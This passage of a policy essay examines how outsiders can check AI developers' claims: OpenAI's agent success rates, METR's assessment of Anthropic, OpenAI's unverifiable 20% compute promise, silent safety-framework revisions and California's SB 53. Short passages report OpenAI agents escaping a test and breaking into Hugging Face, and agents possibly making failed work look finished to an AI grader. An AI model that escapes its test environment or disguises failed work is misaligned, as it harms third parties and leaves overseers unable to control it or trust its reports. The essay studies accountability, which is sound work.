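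In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explained how OpenAI graded such tasks. OpenAI has since updated the method, but the September version shows why these rates are hard to interpret. OpenAI sampled tasks from researchers' everyday use of coding agents. Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

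Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a great deal. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks, and the grader can determine the outcome of only 60, half of which succeeded. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 70%. It isn't obvious whether the reported rate is too high or too low, because an outcome may be unclear for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

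Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, they may delegate more of that work, which can raise the success rate even if the agents haven't improved. At OpenAI's November success rates, the average would be 52% if tasks were split evenly between monitoring and inference code, and 68% if monitoring made up 80% of them and inference code the rest. OpenAI said monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably between January and August. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this bias, because tasks of the same length can be very different in kind. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

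Mistakes by the AI grader are less likely to distort the trend. If the grader counted one in ten failures as successes, a reported 46% would mean a true rate of 40%, and a reported 23% would mean about 14%, so the true improvement would be larger than the reported one. The trend would be misleading only if the grader had become more lenient between March and October, or if newer agents had become better at making failed work look finished.

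OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its figures. It wrote in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with them, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks. Each researcher was running more experiments, but the company also had much more computing power available. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

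OpenAI had something to gain from a good result, though, because in autumn 2025 it had set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements", using its own definition of success.

No outside body appears to have checked the 46% figure. METR worked inside OpenAI in 2026, but it was testing how well the company monitored its agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models, which offer a partial comparison. These tests can show whether models are getting better at this kind of work, but not how often agents finish the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

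OpenAI has said the law should require it and its competitors to track such progress publicly. A common method would at least make it harder for each company to choose the definition that suits it.

### What an invited assessor is worth

METR, an outside assessor, has reviewed Anthropic's figure, while OpenAI's apparently hasn't had an outside review. But Anthropic had a lot of influence over METR's work. Anthropic decided whether to invite METR, could refuse individual requests for data and chose what to remove. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so nobody can tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

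METR also depends on developers' goodwill. It says it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

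An endorsement is stronger evidence when the assessor endorses fewer false claims. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the assessor endorses every true claim. If the assessor also endorses half of all false claims, its endorsement raises the reader's confidence to 67%. If it endorses only one false claim in ten, the reader's confidence rises to 91%.

METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it is nearer the second case. It has a reputation to protect, because developers gain little from inviting an assessor that nobody believes. But while readers can see that METR is willing to criticise, they can seldom learn whether its estimates were right, because the evidence stays private. An assessor could therefore become known for independence by objecting to small problems while missing large ones.

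Even so, the public learned a lot from the assessment. Without METR, outsiders would have had the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" but no sign that Anthropic had privately been less sure, and no index results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were confirming what they already believed. He credits Anthropic for allowing the work, but he wanted fewer redactions and thinks Congress should subpoena the company for the full report.

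Harsher critics of the AI companies think that arrangements like this give them credibility too easily. A developer can look open while choosing a friendly assessor, limiting what it examines and removing material from its findings, and an assessor that hopes to be invited back is unlikely to accuse the developer of bad faith. These critics want outside groups to refuse work whose scope the developer sets unless the limits are public, and want developers to give up the right to approve what assessors publish. METR partly met the first demand when it disclosed the check that Anthropic had dropped, but it couldn't meet the second.

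The critics are right that METR's work was a poor test for deliberate deception. METR relied on records that Anthropic supplied, and even the more thorough of the audits that Brundage and colleagues consider feasible would be much better at catching mistakes than lies. There is no evidence that Anthropic falsified anything, and to do so it would have had to keep its account consistent across about 15 interviews. But if critics are harsher on Anthropic for a redacted assessment than on a rival for having none, other developers will have good reason not to invite METR.

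### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem with pollution audits. It required many factories to have private auditors measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement in 473 factories.

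About half of the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, also chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

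For AI, the most useful change would probably be to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. METR already works without a fee, so a central fund would help it less than it helped Gujarat's auditors. METR instead depends on developers for permission to return. If a regulator chose the assessor and the law guaranteed access, METR could criticise a developer's redactions without risking its next assessment. Somebody other than the developer could also decide which redactions were justified.

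Random assignment would be harder to copy. Few organisations can do this work, and the best known has already worked with five of the largest developers. Each new assessor would also learn a developer's secrets, and developers could reasonably object to that.

Two honest teams could study Anthropic's data and estimate speedups of 1.1 and 2.9, whereas a technician with the right instrument can establish how much soot leaves a chimney. If an assessor's pay depended on matching a second team's repeat measurement, the assessor might learn to give safe, conventional answers. A second team with access to the same records could still catch simpler faults, such as a miscounted survey answer or an unreleased model missing from the data, and could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported the first team's conclusion.

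## Safety promises and California's ban on false safety statements

METR could compare Anthropic's estimate with the company's records because the work had already happened. To check a developer's promise of future safety work, outsiders have to wait, and they need to know what would count as keeping the promise. In 2023 OpenAI made a promise about computing power that nobody outside the company could ever check.

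### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The announcement also invited researchers to join the team, and the promise of that much compute would have appealed to those who could have worked elsewhere.

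Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The six spoke anonymously, and some may have resented losing an internal argument. But Leike had also written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

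OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions, but it responded at the end of July 2024 after five US senators asked about its safety practices. NDTV (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would uphold its promise. Chief executive Sam Altman then described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

The original announcement partly supports Altman, because it promised the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute. But it described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it could keep the promise as Altman restated it without doing any extra research on superintelligent AI.

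Outsiders would have needed to know how much computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it then used for this research and how it meant to spread the 20% over four years to check the promise. OpenAI published none of this. One of Kahn's sources said that even the team never learned how to calculate its share, and suggested several possible readings of the promise. The table shows how much these readings differ if OpenAI's chips could supply 100 units of computing a year in 2023 and the supply then doubled every year.

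| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply every year | 20 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% of the 2023 supply every year | 5 | 20 | 1% |
| 1% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1% |
| 20% of each year's whole supply | 20 | 300 | 20% |

A casual reader might have expected the amount in the last row, which is 15 times the amount in the second or third. Under the third reading, OpenAI owed almost nothing in the first year, so even complete chip records wouldn't have proved by May 2024 that it had broken its promise. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

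OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by committing to, say, 4 million GPU-hours every quarter for a published list of projects, none of them on current products. An outside auditor could have compared that number with the chip logs. Rivals would have learned only that OpenAI had at least 4 million GPU-hours available each quarter. A missed commitment would also have become known within months, while people who had joined because of the promise could still leave for another laboratory. But OpenAI would have had less freedom to move chips when a product needed them.

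### How developers change their published promises

It is much easier to check what a developer has promised in a published document. After a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Developers revise these frameworks, usually with an announcement or a list of changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would miss by relying on the developer's own account of the changes.

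Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could still be found. Seven developers had published more than one. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, when it applied, how binding it was or what had to follow from a test result. Developers had published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

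| What the developer's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, at least by type, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. In their accounts of the revisions, developers failed to convey 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind had illustrated one threshold with AI that doubled the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

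These percentages depend on many judgements about wording. Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass and ran all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's own framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes, so a check by other people or another company's model would be useful. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change fully or in part. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the share that the accounts failed to convey fell from 64% to 49%.

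The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is more reliable, since it appeared in seven of the eight revisions. It doesn't prove that developers were hiding anything, because whoever writes the announcement may be more interested in the new parts of the policy.

This kind of claim is easy to check because both versions are public text that anyone can compare. A developer can't alter the copies in the Internet Archive, which supplied 14 of Zhu's files. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, keeps a log of unannounced edits. However, Zhu couldn't retrieve three versions known to have existed, and in nine cases a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number.

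Developers could also do the comparison for readers by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. Anthropic has done this for five revisions but not for its largest, and its account of that revision failed to convey 58 of the 86 changes. Even a perfect comparison shows only what the developer promised, so outsiders need evidence from inside the company to learn whether it kept the promise.

### What California requires

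Since January 2026, some of these promises have been legally binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is the risk that the model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so each developer largely sets its own standards.

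A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but it doesn't have to list what it changed. Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to convey 60% of changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

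SB 53 also bars developers above the compute threshold from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, which METR criticised, would have a good chance of being exempt, since it matched the company's central estimate.

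The exception covers only a developer's statements, so a large developer that misreads its own framework and fails to follow it has broken the law even if it honestly believed it was complying.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this fine. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier version would have required outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't.

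*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" exactly as California's law does, and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody, and it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to any of the three states.

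Arnold and Llerena also warn that a developer has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them badly, if it only has to report what its assessments find. This matches the disclosure model in which a firm can plausibly claim to know nothing, except that here the firm chooses whether to find out. The reasonableness condition in California's exception may help a little, because a developer that declares a model safe without testing it would struggle to defend the statement as reasonable.

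### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman announced that it was the company's first to reach "high" on its scale of cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, saying the company didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

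OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and didn't claim to have applied the safeguards. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have followed its framework or updated it before the release.

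Anyone can read the framework and form a view on what it required, but outsiders can't easily determine how autonomous the model was. OpenAI had no definitive test and relied on substitute measures and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. This uncertainty would help OpenAI defend its statement that it had complied, because it could argue that its reading was reasonable. The uncertainty would help less against a charge that OpenAI failed to follow the framework, if a court read the text as the Midas Project does.

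The "high" rating is also less clear than Altman's announcement suggested. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but was treating it as if it had. This cautious choice exposed the company to the complaint. Another developer might decide to wait for stronger evidence before rating a model as dangerous, since a lower rating would bring fewer obligations.

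The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did sue OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies.

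These accusations are close to what SB 53 forbids, but the first page of the complaint cites older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. This may be because SB 53 bans only false statements connected with catastrophic risk, and the attack caused far less than $1 billion of damage. The court hasn't ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint also suggests that it is hard to find out what happened inside a developer. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has a reason to resist, since anything it hands over could become evidence against it. But if a state struggles to get the records even with subpoenas, a watchdog that relies on public information has little chance of getting them.

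In August, between the attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggested that the request might also hold back competitors. That is plausible, because OpenAI would need better monitoring after the attack anyway, and a legal requirement would make its rivals pay for better monitoring too.

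### What a fine of $1 million can deter

A developer can expect to profit from a lie when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. For a single violation, SB 53's fine deters only lies worth less than $1 million if detection is certain, or less than $100,000 if the chance of detection is 10%.

These sums are tiny for the developers the law covers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren.

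The fine should be compared with what the developer gains from the lie, not with its whole revenue. Suppose adding the required safeguards would delay a new model by two weeks and cost the developer $20 million in sales. If the developer instead releases the model on time and falsely states that the safeguards are in place, with a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the lie unprofitable. At the maximum fine of $1 million per violation, that would take more than 200 violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer that repeats a false statement, or leaves it on a website for months, commits one violation or many.

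The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is much closer to the amounts at stake. For Anthropic, whose revenue in early 2026 was running at about $33 billion a year, it would be nearly $1 billion.

A developer that breaks SB 53 by making a false safety statement may lose more than the fine. Customers in banking or government might cancel contracts, and investors could sue if the developer had repeated the statement in a prospectus. These losses depend on the public learning that the statement was false, so the chance of detection may matter more than the size of the fine.

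### What employees can reveal

Employees are the people most likely to know whether a safety statement is false. If n employees know the truth and each independently has a chance r of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The Superalignment team had about 25 members at the end. If each had a 2% chance of reporting a broken promise, there would be a 40% chance of at least one report. At 5% each, it would be 72%. So a lie that many people know about is risky even if nearly all of them are too loyal or afraid to report it.

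The formula is too optimistic when the same threat silences everybody. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. His sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Altman denied knowing about the provision and said OpenAI had never used it, but a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI later promised the senators that it wouldn't enforce most such agreements.

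A California Assembly analysis of an earlier state bill quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks. SB 53 tries to make it safer for employees to share that knowledge themselves. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. It also bans contracts that prevent these reports, the usual way around such protections. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

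If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the law offers no reward for reporting, so an employee with valuable shares may still prefer to say nothing.

These rules cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster may know that a safety team never got its chips but not be covered, though other California laws may protect that person. The new rules also don't cover leaks to journalists, and the public learned about the 20% through such a leak. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries due from January 2027 will contain only anonymous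 totals. Customers may therefore never hear about a lie that an employee reported, whether or not the developer is fined.

Better detection can't make up for the low fine. In the delayed-release example, if whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 10% to 72%, the penalty needed to deter the lie would fall from $200 million to about $28 million. That is still 28 times the maximum for one violation, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and staff who no longer wanted to work for the developer.

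### Whether liability makes developers say less

A developer can avoid making false statements by making fewer statements, and a lawyer may well recommend this. If liability for safety statements leads developers to stay silent, the public could know less about the risks than it did before the law.

A fine too small to deter lies could still discourage honesty, because a lie can be worth a great deal to a developer, while a frank statement about risk often brings it very little. Suppose an honest blog post about a worrying test result would earn a developer $20,000 of goodwill, and its lawyers see a 3% chance that the post leads to a dispute costing $1 million. The expected cost is $30,000, so the developer doesn't publish. The same $1 million penalty wouldn't deter a lie worth $20 million.

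The good-faith exception reduces this problem because an honest and reasonably careful developer should win the dispute, though it would still have to pay lawyers and hand over documents. The exception also gives a dishonest developer a defence, particularly if its framework is vague enough to be read in several ways.

SB 53 limits how much developers can leave unsaid by requiring them to publish frameworks and risk summaries. They can remove trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Vagueness is harder to prevent. A developer that promises to act when AI doubles the pace of its research may have to explain a measured speedup of 1.97 times, while one that refers to a "substantial" acceleration has much more room to decide whether its promise applies. A developer could also leave a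 costly promise out of its framework, and it has good reason to, because including the promise would create a legal duty to keep it. OpenAI would have had that duty if it had written its 20% promise into a framework covered by SB 53.

There is little evidence yet that the law is leading developers to weaken their promises. Zhu traced changes to existing commitments and found that 78% of those in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect weakened the commitment, compared with 72% of those in revisions completed afterwards. The numbers are small, and some developers may have loosened their promises in 2025 because they expected the law.

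Liability should discourage honest statements least when they concern simple facts. A developer knows whether it ran a test or switched on a safeguard before release, so it can report this truthfully with almost no legal risk. It is much less sure whether a model has long-range autonomy, so a heavy penalty for being wrong would give it a strong reason not to publish its best guess.
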